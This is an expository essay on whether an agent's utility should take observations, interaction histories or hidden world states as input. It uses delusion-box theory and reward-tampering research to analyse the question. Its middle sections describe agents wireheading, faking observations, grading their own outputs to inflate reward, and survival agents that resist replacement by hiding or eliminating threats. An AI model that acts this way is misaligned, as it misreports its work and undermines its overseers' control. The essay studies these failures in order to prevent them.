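# Observation-based utility versus utility over unobserved world states

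## Agents, environments and when two environments count as the same

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and decision theory describes a rational agent as one that acts to maximize the expected value of that number. This description does not specify the function's input, which may be the agent's observations or states of the world that the agent never sees. The two choices can lead to different behaviour.

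A woman who pays for a mosquito net for a family in Africa wants it to hang over somebody's bed, but she will probably never learn whether it did. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a donation of this kind to show what the classical theory of reinforcement learning leaves out. In that theory, an agent learns from a numerical reward that it perceives at every step, and the donor perceives no such reward. Her wish is hard to model formally because she learns about the world only through observations and affects it only through actions. If two environments would produce the same observations in response to every possible course of action, she could not tell them apart. A formal model must therefore explain in what sense she can want the net to be used, as opposed to wanting a thank-you letter.

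### Actions, observations and expected utility

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, takes a very wide view of what an agent is: any system with an input stream and an output stream, and so anything that acts and observes. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ from a finite set A and then receives an observation oₜ from a finite set O. The interaction history after n steps is the sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after every history. The environment is whatever fixes the probability of the next observation, given the history and the action just taken, and μ(o | h, a) stands for that probability. Policy and environment together settle how likely each history is:

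Pr(a₁o₁a₂o₂… | π, μ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁, a₂) · …

The factors alternate between the agent's and the environment's. Write μ(h) for the product of the environment's factors alone.

An agent rarely knows which environment it is in. The Bayesian remedy, as Hutter describes it, is to replace the one true environment by a weighted mixture of candidates. The weights w(μ) add up to 1 and form the prior. After a history h the agent multiplies each weight by μ(h) and rescales:

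w(μ | h) = w(μ) · μ(h) / Σ w(ν) · ν(h), with the sum over all candidates ν.

The new weights are the posterior. The policy's factors would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Suppose the donor thinks her charity is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful charity sends a photograph of the hanging net with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.2. Receiving a photograph then raises her probability that the charity is careful from 0.5 to 0.8.

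For a utility function U on histories of n steps, the expected utility of a policy is

The expected utility of a policy π is EU(π) = Σ w(μ) · Pr(h | π, μ) · U(h), where the sum is over all candidate environments μ and all histories h of length n.

This works because U takes a history as its input. The donor's wish is about a net, which does not appear in the sequence of actions and observations a₁o₁…aₙoₙ. The difference between histories and world states is easy to overlook. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments*, for example, lists preferences over states of the world alongside stimuli and past experiences as things an agent is given.

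### Hidden states and beliefs

U can take the net as an input only if the model contains a net. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is a standard reference. A POMDP has a set S of states, along with actions, observations and two probability rules. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the agent takes action a. The observation rule M(o | s) gives the probability that state s produces observation o. The agent receives o but not s, so the states are hidden. The process begins in a start state s₀; action a₁ moves it to s₁, which produces o₁, and so on. Most definitions add a reward for each state and action. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), a mathematical study of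 the theory that the brain is a prediction machine, omits the reward. We omit it here too, because what the agent should value is in dispute.

Given a start state, or a probability for each possible one, a POMDP fixes the probability of every next observation. It is therefore an environment. The agent's belief state b assigns a probability to each hidden state, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief b′ after action a and observation o:

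b′(s′) = M(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a), with the sum over all states s.

The tiger problem is a standard example with two states, in which a tiger waits behind either the left door or the right one. In the version in *POMDP Tutorial*, an agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula leaves b unchanged and only the first factor changes the belief. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, hearing a growl from the left raises it to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and a growl from the right would then bring it back to 0.85. The agent needs to carry forward only its belief state, because two histories that lead to the same belief lead to the same predictions.

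Uncertainty about the environment is a form of uncertainty about the state. If we combine several POMDPs into one large POMDP, with no transitions between the parts, a prior over environments becomes a belief about the start state. This construction also lets us compare states from different models.

### Interaction equivalence

The tiger is hidden, but the agent can open a door. Some differences between models never reach the agent by any route. Two environments μ and ν are interaction equivalent if every policy produces the same probabilities of histories in both:

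Pr(h | π, μ) = Pr(h | π, ν) for every policy π and every history h.

This condition can be checked without searching through all policies, because the agent's factors are the same on both sides. It holds exactly when every fixed sequence of actions gives each sequence of observations the same probability in μ as in ν. Castro, Panangaden and Precup call this test "trajectory equivalence" in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, and require rewards to agree as well. In Kosoy's formal space of environments, two members that yield the same histories under every policy are provably the same point, so her framework cannot represent any further difference between them.

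The definition covers every policy, not only the one the agent follows. The donor stays at home and learns nothing, but she could have flown out to look, and she would have seen different things in a world where the net hangs over a bed than in one where a thief sold it. Those worlds are therefore not interaction equivalent. Failing to detect a fact is much weaker than being in a position where nobody could detect it, and Kosoy accordingly treats the well-being of people in Africa as measurable.

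If two environments μ and ν are interaction-equivalent, so that μ(h) = ν(h) for every history h, no experiment can help the agent tell them apart. The ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the ratio of their prior weights.

Two interaction-equivalent models can differ greatly. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) discuss such models in the context of designing simulated worlds for testing AI agents. They call the full collection of outcome probabilities given actions an "interface", and a process with states that generates it a "world model". One interface has many world models. A simulation built for a simple robot could include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but a far smaller simulation without them could give the robot the same interface. Rosas and colleagues also prove that every interface has a world model whose state is just the interaction history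 so far.

This last result is awkward for the donor. Any model of her situation that contains a village, a bed and a net is interaction equivalent to another model that contains only a record of what she did and saw, together with the odds of what she will see next. A utility function that counts nets over beds has nothing to count in the second model. To say that her goal concerns the first model, she needs a standard of sameness under which the two differ.

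### Bisimulation

Computer scientists have long used a stricter standard, bisimulation, which compares states as well as outputs. Milner and Park invented it around 1980 to study concurrent processes, according to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Larsen and Skou, among others, extended it to probabilistic systems, and Givan and colleagues defined it for Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state directly.

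Suppose that every state s carries a label L(s). Sort the states into classes. The sorting is a (probabilistic) bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions:

1. L(s) = L(t).
2. For every action a and every class C, Σ T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | t, a), with both sums over the states s′ in C.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. Bisimilarity is strict because the second condition refers to the classes themselves. Bisimilar states look alike and have equal chances of moving into each class, and the states within each class also look alike and have equal chances of moving into each class, and so on without end. For a POMDP, the natural label L(s) is the state's whole observation distribution M(· | s), which *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* uses to compare the states of two different POMDPs.

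Which states are bisimilar depends heavily on the labels. If every state has the same label, all the states can be put into one class. Each state then moves into that class with probability 1 under every action, so both conditions hold and all the states are bisimilar, however different their transitions. Transition probabilities can distinguish two states only if states with different labels can be reached from them. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* encounters this problem when comparing processes without their observations, because the comparison collapses everything to a single point. If every state instead has a unique label, no two distinct states are bisimilar.

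The useful choices of label lie somewhere between, and the mathematics does not determine which one to use. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* gives the usual rule, that any further observables, such as rewards, should match too. But the definition does not restrict labels to things the agent can perceive. If somebody who cares about nets adds "net in use" to the label, states that were bisimilar before may no longer be. The question of whether two states are bisimilar is incomplete until the labels are specified.

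When states are labelled with their observation rules, two POMDPs with bisimilar start states are interaction equivalent. Rosas and colleagues use this to shrink a world model by merging its bisimilar states without changing its interface. But two POMDPs can be interaction equivalent without having bisimilar start states, as an example with a single coin shows.

### The two-coin example

In two example environments, called early and late, the agent's actions have no effect. In both, the agent sees a blank at step 1 and the result of a single fair coin toss from step 2 onward. In the early environment, the coin lands before step 1 and stays hidden during that step. In the late environment, the toss happens between steps 1 and 2.

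| Environment | From the start state | States at step 1 (all show a blank) | From step 1 to step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | E moves to e₁ or e₂, probability ½ each | e₁ (coin lies heads up), e₂ (coin lies tails up) | e₁ moves to H and e₂ moves to T, with certainty |
| Late | L moves to m, with certainty | m (no toss yet) | m moves to H or T, probability ½ each |

State H shows heads, state T shows tails, and neither ever changes. The agent receives nothing from the start states E and L, so both can be labelled blank.

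The environments are interaction equivalent. The probability of a blank followed by heads is ½ · 1 in the early environment and 1 · ½ in the late one. The same goes for tails, and from step 3 onwards both environments repeat the result with certainty. No action changes these probabilities, so every fixed sequence of actions, and hence every policy, gives the same probabilities in both environments.

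Their start states are nonetheless not bisimilar. Suppose some bisimulation put E and L in the same class, and let C be the class that contains m. L moves into C with probability 1, so by the second condition E must too. E moves to e₁ or e₂ with probability ½ each, so both must belong to C, and e₁ must be bisimilar to m. H and T have different labels, so they are in different classes. The process moves into the class of H with probability 1 from e₁ but with probability ½ from m. This violates the second condition, so no such bisimulation exists.

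Castro and colleagues use the same kind of example, in which one process branches early and the other late, to prove that equal trajectories do not imply bisimilarity. Song, Feng and Zhang (2015), in *Decentralized Bisimulation for Multiagent Systems*, present it as a game in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob guesses the result. Alice can either announce the start of the game and then toss the coin, or toss it in secret and then make the announcement. Bob cannot tell which she has done, and the order should not affect his chances, but state-based bisimulation still distinguishes the two strategies.

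Song and colleagues argue that classical bisimulation separates Alice's two strategies because it lets one agent's choices depend on the full history of the others. If Bob could choose his guess according to the state Alice has secretly reached, he would win every time if the coin had already landed, but only half the time if she had yet to toss it. The distinction is real, but only somebody with access to the hidden state could exploit it. Song and colleagues regard that as a defect for their purposes, and they define a coarser relation that compares probability distributions over states and counts the two strategies as the same.

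A single agent's beliefs can be compared in a similar way. After the blank, an agent that knows it is in the early environment believes in e₁ and e₂ with probability ½ each, and one that knows it is in the late environment is certain of m. These beliefs are about different states, but they give the same probabilities for everything the agent could observe from then on. Castro and colleagues prove that, in general, two belief states yield the same trajectories exactly when they are bisimilar in a strong sense, which requires the updated beliefs to be bisimilar after each action and each observation. This is because a belief, an action and an observation together determine the next belief, so there is no hidden branching that bisimilarity, the stricter test, could detect. Kosoy's instrumental states, which she identifies by how they would respond to every possible policy from now on, also belong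 at this coarser level.

Bisimulation between states therefore draws finer distinctions than interaction equivalence, but bisimulation between beliefs does not have to. The right choice depends on the use. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* finds state-by-state matching too strict as an account of how a brain's model relates to the world, since a model can predict well without copying the world's structure. But a person with a goal about the hidden states may want that structure preserved.

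### What a utility function can take as its input

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* offers a classification of goals by the type of thing they are about. It assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and the world, and it works with four sets: environmental states E, observations O, actions A, and the internal states I of the agent itself. Four maps connect them. In the notation of *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, where ΔX means the probability distributions over a set X, they are

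- observe: E → ΔO
- orient: O × I → ΔI
- decide: I → ΔA
- execute: E × A → ΔE

A basic utility function has the signature U: X × ℕ → ℝ, where X is one of the four sets or a combination of them, and the number in ℕ is the time step. The agent maximises the expected sum of U over time. An agent with X = E might be a paperclip maximiser, whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe. An agent with X = O might play a game because it values seeing a high score, or try to build itself a perfect virtual reality. An agent with X = I might care only about being happy, and an agent with X = A might care only about twitching. Mixtures are common. For example, a utilitarian who also refuses to perform certain acts has a utility function on E × A.

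Each term of that sum depends on a single step. When X = O, the function therefore cannot express a preference for seeing the same colour twice in a row unless it also takes the agent's memory as input. Letting the function take a whole sequence removes this restriction, and the interaction history then becomes a possible input.

The essay also considers utility functions over the maps themselves, which raise a difficulty for valuing a whole environment. An agent controls its decide map. If its utility depends only on observe or execute, it can change nothing it cares about, and every policy scores the same. A utility function over environments can guide action only if it applies to the environment as it stands after each history, because actions affect how the world would respond from then on.

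Four kinds of input matter for the donor. In the table, n is the number of steps, and S is the set of hidden states of a POMDP. S corresponds to the essay's E.

| Input | Signature | What the donor would want |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Oⁿ → ℝ | A photograph of the net arrives |
| Interaction history | (A × O)ⁿ → ℝ | She pays for a net, and a photograph arrives |
| Hidden states | Sⁿ → ℝ | The net hangs over a bed |
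| The environment's responses to every policy | environments → ℝ | Anyone who went to look would find the net over a bed |

Only a hidden-state utility can treat interaction-equivalent environments differently. When U takes observations or histories as input, the environment affects expected utility only through Pr(h | π, μ), which is the same for interaction-equivalent environments under every policy. When U takes the environment's responses as input, that input is the same for both environments. A hidden-state utility could assign one value to a coin that lies hidden at step 1 and another to a coin still in the air.

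Given a goal about something the agent does not observe, does some function of observations, of histories or of an environment's responses rank the agent's policies in the same order as the goal does? If a goal does need hidden states, what determines which states those are? Interaction-equivalent models can contain quite different hidden states, and no history will ever give evidence for one of these models over another.

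## The delusion box: why goals about observations invite tampering with them

A donor who only wants to receive a photograph of a hanging net can either pay for a net or fake the picture. If her utility function takes only observations as input, the two photographs have the same value, and the fake may well arrive sooner. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this problem in a formal model in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave four idealized agents a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them, and worked out which agents would use it.

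### How the box works

The construction divides the environment into an inner environment and the box. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent outputs an action with two parts, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩. Here d is a program for the box and aᵉ is an action in the inner environment.
2. The inner environment takes in aᵉ and produces an observation oᵉ.
3. The box runs d on oᵉ, and the agent receives the result, o = d(oᵉ).

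At the start, d is the identity function, so the agent receives what the inner environment produces. Later the agent can choose any function d: O → O, including one that ignores oᵉ and always returns the same value.

Together, the inner environment and the box form an ordinary environment. The agent has no special knowledge of the box, and at first does not know that its actions have two parts. It has a prior over many possible environments, some of which contain a box, and P(DB) is the probability it currently gives to the ones that do. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P(DB) as high as each argument needs. They also assume that the inner environment cannot read d, so it cannot react to the program the agent has chosen.

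If an agent can tell two inner environments apart, adding a delusion box does not make them interaction equivalent, because the agent can always leave d alone. A donor with a box could still find out what happened to the net, but her utility function may give her no reason to look.

All four agents maximize expected utility, but they differ in what they value and how much weight they give each future step. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with the history h, meaning those that would produce the observations in h in response to the actions in h.

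| Agent | Utility of a history h | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, with the weight halving at each one |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
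| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step that lies m steps ahead |

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2011) remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. The agents are also theoretical ideals that a real computer may not be able to run.

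### The reinforcement-learning agent

Each of this agent's observations consists of a reward r and other information. The agent can program the box to replace r with 1 and pass everything else through unchanged. This is usually called wireheading, after an experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the box a precise analogue of that experiment for reinforcement learners, but not for agents without a reward signal.

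Whether the agent uses the box depends on P(DB) and on r̄, the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. If it uses the box, it gets a reward of 1 wherever a box exists and at least 0 elsewhere. If it does not, it gets r̄ wherever a box exists and at most 1 elsewhere. Its expected reward per step is therefore

- with the box: at least P(DB)
- without the box: at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄)

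Using the box is certainly better once the first quantity exceeds the second, which happens when

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At P(DB) = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.70 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.65. For r̄ = 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A more rewarding task can therefore delay the tampering, but the threshold stays below 1 unless the task gives the maximum reward at every step.

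The agent may well start trying to use the box sooner than this. The derivation makes the worst-case assumption that trying gives a reward of 0 in worlds without a box, and it makes the most favorable assumption about leaving the box alone. If sending a program to a nonexistent box does not reduce the agent's reward, any positive P(DB) is enough to make the agent try, provided that r̄ is below 1.

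Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, proved a related result that doesn't involve uncertainty about whether a box exists. In their POMDP, the reward depends only on the observation. One action manipulates the observation and gives a reward of 1 whatever the hidden state, while actions that work on the task give an expected reward of at most r_task, which is below 1. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Manipulating the observation at every step earns 1/(1 − γ) in total. Starting with a task action earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r_task less. This difference does not depend on γ, so a more patient agent has just as much reason to tamper.

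Africa and Ting also trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to summarize news articles in one sentence and grade its own summaries. When the model's grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the quality of the summaries, measured against reference texts, stayed near 0.05. When that measure of quality was the reward instead, quality reached about 0.20.

### The goal-seeking agent

The goal-seeking agent tries to meet a condition on its sequence of observations, g(o₁, …, oₙ), and has no reward to overwrite. It prefers to meet the condition early because each step of delay halves the value of success, and the box is attractive because it can save time.

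Let k be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal from now on, and let l be the number of steps the agent needs to bring about such observations through the inner environment. The box can produce the shortest sequence directly, so l is at least k. Using the box is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻ᵏ, and working in the inner environment is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

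P(DB) > 2ᵏ⁻ˡ.

Suppose the box can fake the goal with 3 observations and the real route takes 10 steps. The threshold is then 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. An agent that gives the box only a 1 percent chance of working does better by trying it, since 0.01 · 2⁻³ is 0.00125 and 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00098. Each further step on the real route halves the threshold. If the real route is as short as the fake one, the threshold is 1 and this argument gives no reason to use the box.

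This result applies to a narrower class of goals than the name "goal-seeking" suggests. The function g takes only observations as input, so a faked photograph satisfies it as fully as a genuine one. The result applies to a donor who wants a photograph, but not to one who wants the net to hang over a bed, because no program in the box can hang a net. Two proposed remedies change the input of the utility function. Dewey replies that the function can give a low value to histories in which the agent has made its own sensors unreliable. Hibbard describes an agent that declines the box because it computes utility from a learned model of the world.

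### The prediction-seeking agent

This agent gains 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It will often be wrong about a complex world, but it can always be right if its box only outputs 0. It first has to discover that it has a box, but Ring and Orseau argue that this takes fewer mistakes than learning the true environment. They say each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior weight, so the agent makes roughly log₂(1/p) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight p. If all the environments with a box have a combined prior weight of 1/8 and the true environment has a weight of 1/1024, the agent needs about 3 errors to conclude that a box exists and about 10 to identify the true environment. After the first 3, it can avoid further errors by programming the box to produce a predictable sequence.

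This agent is blind from then on, because it has to overwrite the observations that would tell it about the inner environment. The goal-seeking agent generally has to do so too. But the reinforcement-learning agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world.

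### The knowledge-seeking agent

The fourth agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible, which means making ρ(h) small. Ring and Orseau argue that its optimal version, which knows the true environment but still values histories by −ρ(h), will not consistently use the box. If the agent programs the box to output only 1s, every environment that contains a box predicts 1s, so the observations rule none of them out. In the example above, ρ(h) then cannot fall below 1/8. Observations from the inner environment can also rule out the false environments that contain a box, lowering ρ(h) towards 1/1024. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

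The value −ρ(h) depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent learns nothing about the inner environment from a 1 that follows the program "always output 1", but it may learn a great deal from a 1 that comes from the inner environment. The prediction-seeking agent's utility also depends on its actions, since they affect what it predicts, yet that agent uses the box. Including actions in the utility function's input is therefore not enough to prevent tampering.

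In an interview published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained that an agent can fake a reward but cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would insert into its own observations. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

In the same interview, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In others, it may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever, and he accepted that one could call this self-delusion. Suppose there are two candidate environments, each with a prior weight of ½. In both, the agent can watch a television that shows a new fair coin toss each step, or look at a lamp that is always on in one environment and always off in the other. With random environments, ρ(h) becomes the weighted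 average of the probabilities the candidates assign to the observations in h. After ten steps of television, ρ(h) is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, because any particular sequence of ten tosses has that probability in both environments. After ten steps of looking at the lamp, ρ(h) is still ½. An agent that minimizes ρ(h) therefore prefers the television, although it can learn which environment it is in only by looking at the lamp.

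A box that could run random programs would have the same effect as the television. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore claims that a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations, provided the programs in the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved the problem of noise by changing the utility function. Their agent, KL-KSA, maximizes its expected information gain, which measures how far the posterior weights have moved from the prior ones:

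Σ w(ν | h) · log₂(w(ν | h) / w(ν)), with the sum over all candidates ν.

The television leaves the weights at ½ and ½, so the gain is 0. Looking at the lamp once changes them to 1 and 0, a gain of 1 bit. Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

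The older agent remains sound when every candidate environment is deterministic. Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that it is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set the weight of each future step. Strong asymptotic optimality means that the difference in value between the agent's policy and the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) lists this property for both the older agent and KL-KSA in deterministic computable environments.

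None of this gives the donor what she wants. A knowledge-seeking agent would want to learn whether the net hangs over a bed, but it would not mind if the answer were no. Hibbard similarly objects that the utility functions of such agents are very specialized, and he looks for a remedy that would suit many different goals.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agent has risked nothing by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and write the agent's program. The program is now part of the inner environment, although an external, infinitely fast computer runs it. The agent's action gains a third part, which proposes the agent's next program, and the environment returns the program that actually runs. This makes the agent mortal, in the sense that another program can replace it.

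Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its original program is in place and 0 otherwise. They argue that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a box behaves exactly like this survival agent, under two special assumptions:

- Only one other program can replace the agent. This program, the "simpleton", always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The true reward can also appear in the part of the observation that carries other information, so the agent can alter its reward without losing any information about the world.

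The optimal agent sets its reward to 1 while its own program is running, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton takes over. The survival agent's utility function assigns the same values. The two agents also use the same weights for future steps, so they choose the same actions.

The argument covers only an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to expect that a learning agent will become similar to such an agent over time, and that real reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box could behave this way, but they prove neither claim.

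A survival agent has some reason to study the world, since it needs to recognize threats, but it may stop exploring too early. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box generally hides the dangers they need to watch for. Such an agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent must also protect its program in order to learn, but it does not become merely a survival agent, because staying intact does not guarantee that it will learn anything new.

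### Experiments with trained agents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small world in which an agent can modify its observations. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and standing on a cell with a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent. Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to modify their observations instead of watering the plants. The paper also asks how such an agent could know that the bucket is not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models into a text version of this world without training them on it. GPT-5-mini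 scored 13.26 on tomatoes that looked watered but 3.41 on tomatoes that were, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

In Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents tampered far more than their reward justified. They had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for finishing and for reducing three artificial "needs", such as a need to see new views. The agents observed the levels of these needs, and in some runs they had an extra action that reset all three to zero. They solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. But reducing the needs could yield a total reward of at most 0.75 per attempt, however often the agent reset them. Metoyer found solutions that earned more than this in all 200 sampled layouts of each task, and the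 best of them used the reset only once or twice. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of the first task. Ring and Orseau's arguments explain tampering as a way to gain utility, but these agents lost reward by tampering, so the cause here was a failure of learning.

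## Utility over whole interaction histories

A donor who fakes a photograph knows that she did. The fake may look exactly like a genuine photograph, but her interaction history also includes making it. A utility function that takes the whole history as input can therefore give the two photographs different values. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) designed an agent that relies on this. He wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning, which in his view can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, whatever their builders want.

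### Dewey's observation-utility maximizer

Suppose the agent has the history g behind it at step k, and the interaction will end after m steps. Dewey's agent chooses the action

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σ P(h | g, a) · U(h), with the sum over all complete histories h of length m.

P(h | g, a) is the agent's current probability that the whole interaction will be h if the agent now takes action a. Dewey calls the agent an observation-utility maximizer. The name is misleading because U is a utility over histories, which include the agent's actions as well as its observations.

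Dewey meant U to estimate how good the real-world outcome is, given everything in the history. An early draft of the paper wrote this as an average over possible outcomes r, each with a value V(r):

U(h) = Σ P(r | h) · V(r).

For the donor, let V be 1 if a net she paid for hangs over a bed and 0 otherwise. As before, her charity is equally likely to be careful or careless, and it sends a photograph with probability 0.8 if careful and 0.2 if careless. Suppose that a careful charity always hangs the net and a careless one never does. The donor can fake a photograph by arranging to receive a convincing picture whatever the charity does. The last column shows what happens if U ignores her actions and assigns 0.8 whenever she receives a photograph and 0.2 whenever she doesn't.

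| Plan | Probability of a photograph | U with a photograph | U without one | Expected utility | Expected utility if U ignores actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and wait | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pay and fake | 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Fake without paying | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.8 |

With Dewey's U, faking gains her nothing. She would have received the fake from either kind of charity, so her probability that the net is hanging stays at 0.5. Dewey makes the same argument about tampering in general. If the agent interferes with its sensors, the history will contain evidence of the interference, so U will discount the sensors' readings and the agent can expect no benefit. A delusion box would also be useless to such an agent, because the program it sends to the box is one of its actions and therefore part of the history.

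Dewey also considered an agent that rewrites U itself. The agent compares possible futures by its current U, and a future in which it has a different utility function will usually score badly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later treated tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems, and proposed different design principles for each.

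### Does tampering leave usable evidence?

The argument about sensors depends on how U weighs the evidence. Suppose the person who wrote the donor's U knew about photo-editing software but not about a website that sends a picture of a hanging net to anyone who asks. U might then give 0.8 to a history in which the donor receives the picture after ordering it. The history includes her order, but U does not lower the photograph's value because of it, so ordering is worth 0.8 and paying is worth 0.5.

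Mennen (2012) argues in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* that history utilities in general can penalize actions that look like tampering, but that the penalties have to be perfect because the agent will exploit any flaw in them. Mennen adds that writing U as a function of histories gives a designer little help in finding such penalties.

A fixed U is particularly dangerous when the agent's predictions improve with experience. The agent may discover a way to produce photographs that its designer never considered. Its predictions will then account for the new method, but U will still be based on the designer's old theory of the sensors. Dewey's averaging formula avoids this problem if P(r | h) comes from the same prior as the agent's predictions, because what the agent learns about the website then also lowers the value of the website's pictures. The agent can still be wrong about the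 website, but it has no reason to order a picture that it believes is worthless as evidence.

Tyler (2011) recommended Dewey's paper in a Usenet thread also titled *Learning What to Value*, and Curt Welch replied that any such machine must contain hardware that computes expected utility. Welch thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would realize that it could modify this hardware, so wireheading would always remain possible. Tyler disagreed that all such systems would tamper, but thought it likely unless their designers took special care. Dewey's equation does not favour the modification, because a large number in a register does not make U(h) large. Welch's objection is about whether engineers can build a machine that keeps choosing according to the equation.

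### Replacing a hidden-state utility with a history utility

Dewey's averaging formula implies that, for an agent with a fixed prior, any utility function over hidden states can be replaced by one over interaction histories without changing the expected utility of any policy.

Let s be the full sequence of hidden states, including which candidate environment is the true one, and let u(s) be a bounded utility function. Write π(h) for the product of the policy's factors in the probability of h. Write ν(h, s) for the probability, averaged over the prior, that the environment produces the states s and the observations in h when the agent takes the actions in h. The policy depends only on the history, so

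Pr(h, s | π) = π(h) · ν(h, s).

Let ν(h) be the sum of ν(h, s) over all s. The replacement for u is its expected value given the history:

ũ(h) = E[u | h] = Σ u(s) · ν(h, s) / ν(h), with the sum over all s.

The policy's factors have cancelled, so ũ is the same function for every policy. The expected utility of π under u is then

Σ π(h) · ν(h, s) · u(s) = Σ π(h) · ν(h) · ũ(h),

where the sum on the left is over h and s and the sum on the right is over h alone. The right-hand side is the expected utility of π under ũ. Histories with ν(h) = 0 never occur, so ũ can take any value there.

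Kosoy makes the same replacement one step at a time and calls the result the "perceived effective reward". It preserves the expected utility of every policy when the agent discounts later rewards by a constant factor per step.

The donor can therefore care about the net itself and still choose exactly as if she cared about ũ. A goal about something hidden does not by itself require a utility function whose input is hidden. The result also applies to Mennen's proposed alternative, in which utility depends on the agent's actions and the program that generates the world. Averaging that utility over the programs consistent with each history gives a history utility with the same optimal policies. In that sense the perfect penalties for tampering exist, but a designer needs a prior and a hidden-state utility to calculate them.

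### Rewards for beliefs

A version of this replacement was already standard in work on POMDPs. Kaelbling and colleagues turn a POMDP with a reward R(s, a) into a problem in which the agent's belief b is the state, and define the reward for taking action a with belief b as

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a), with the sum over all states s.

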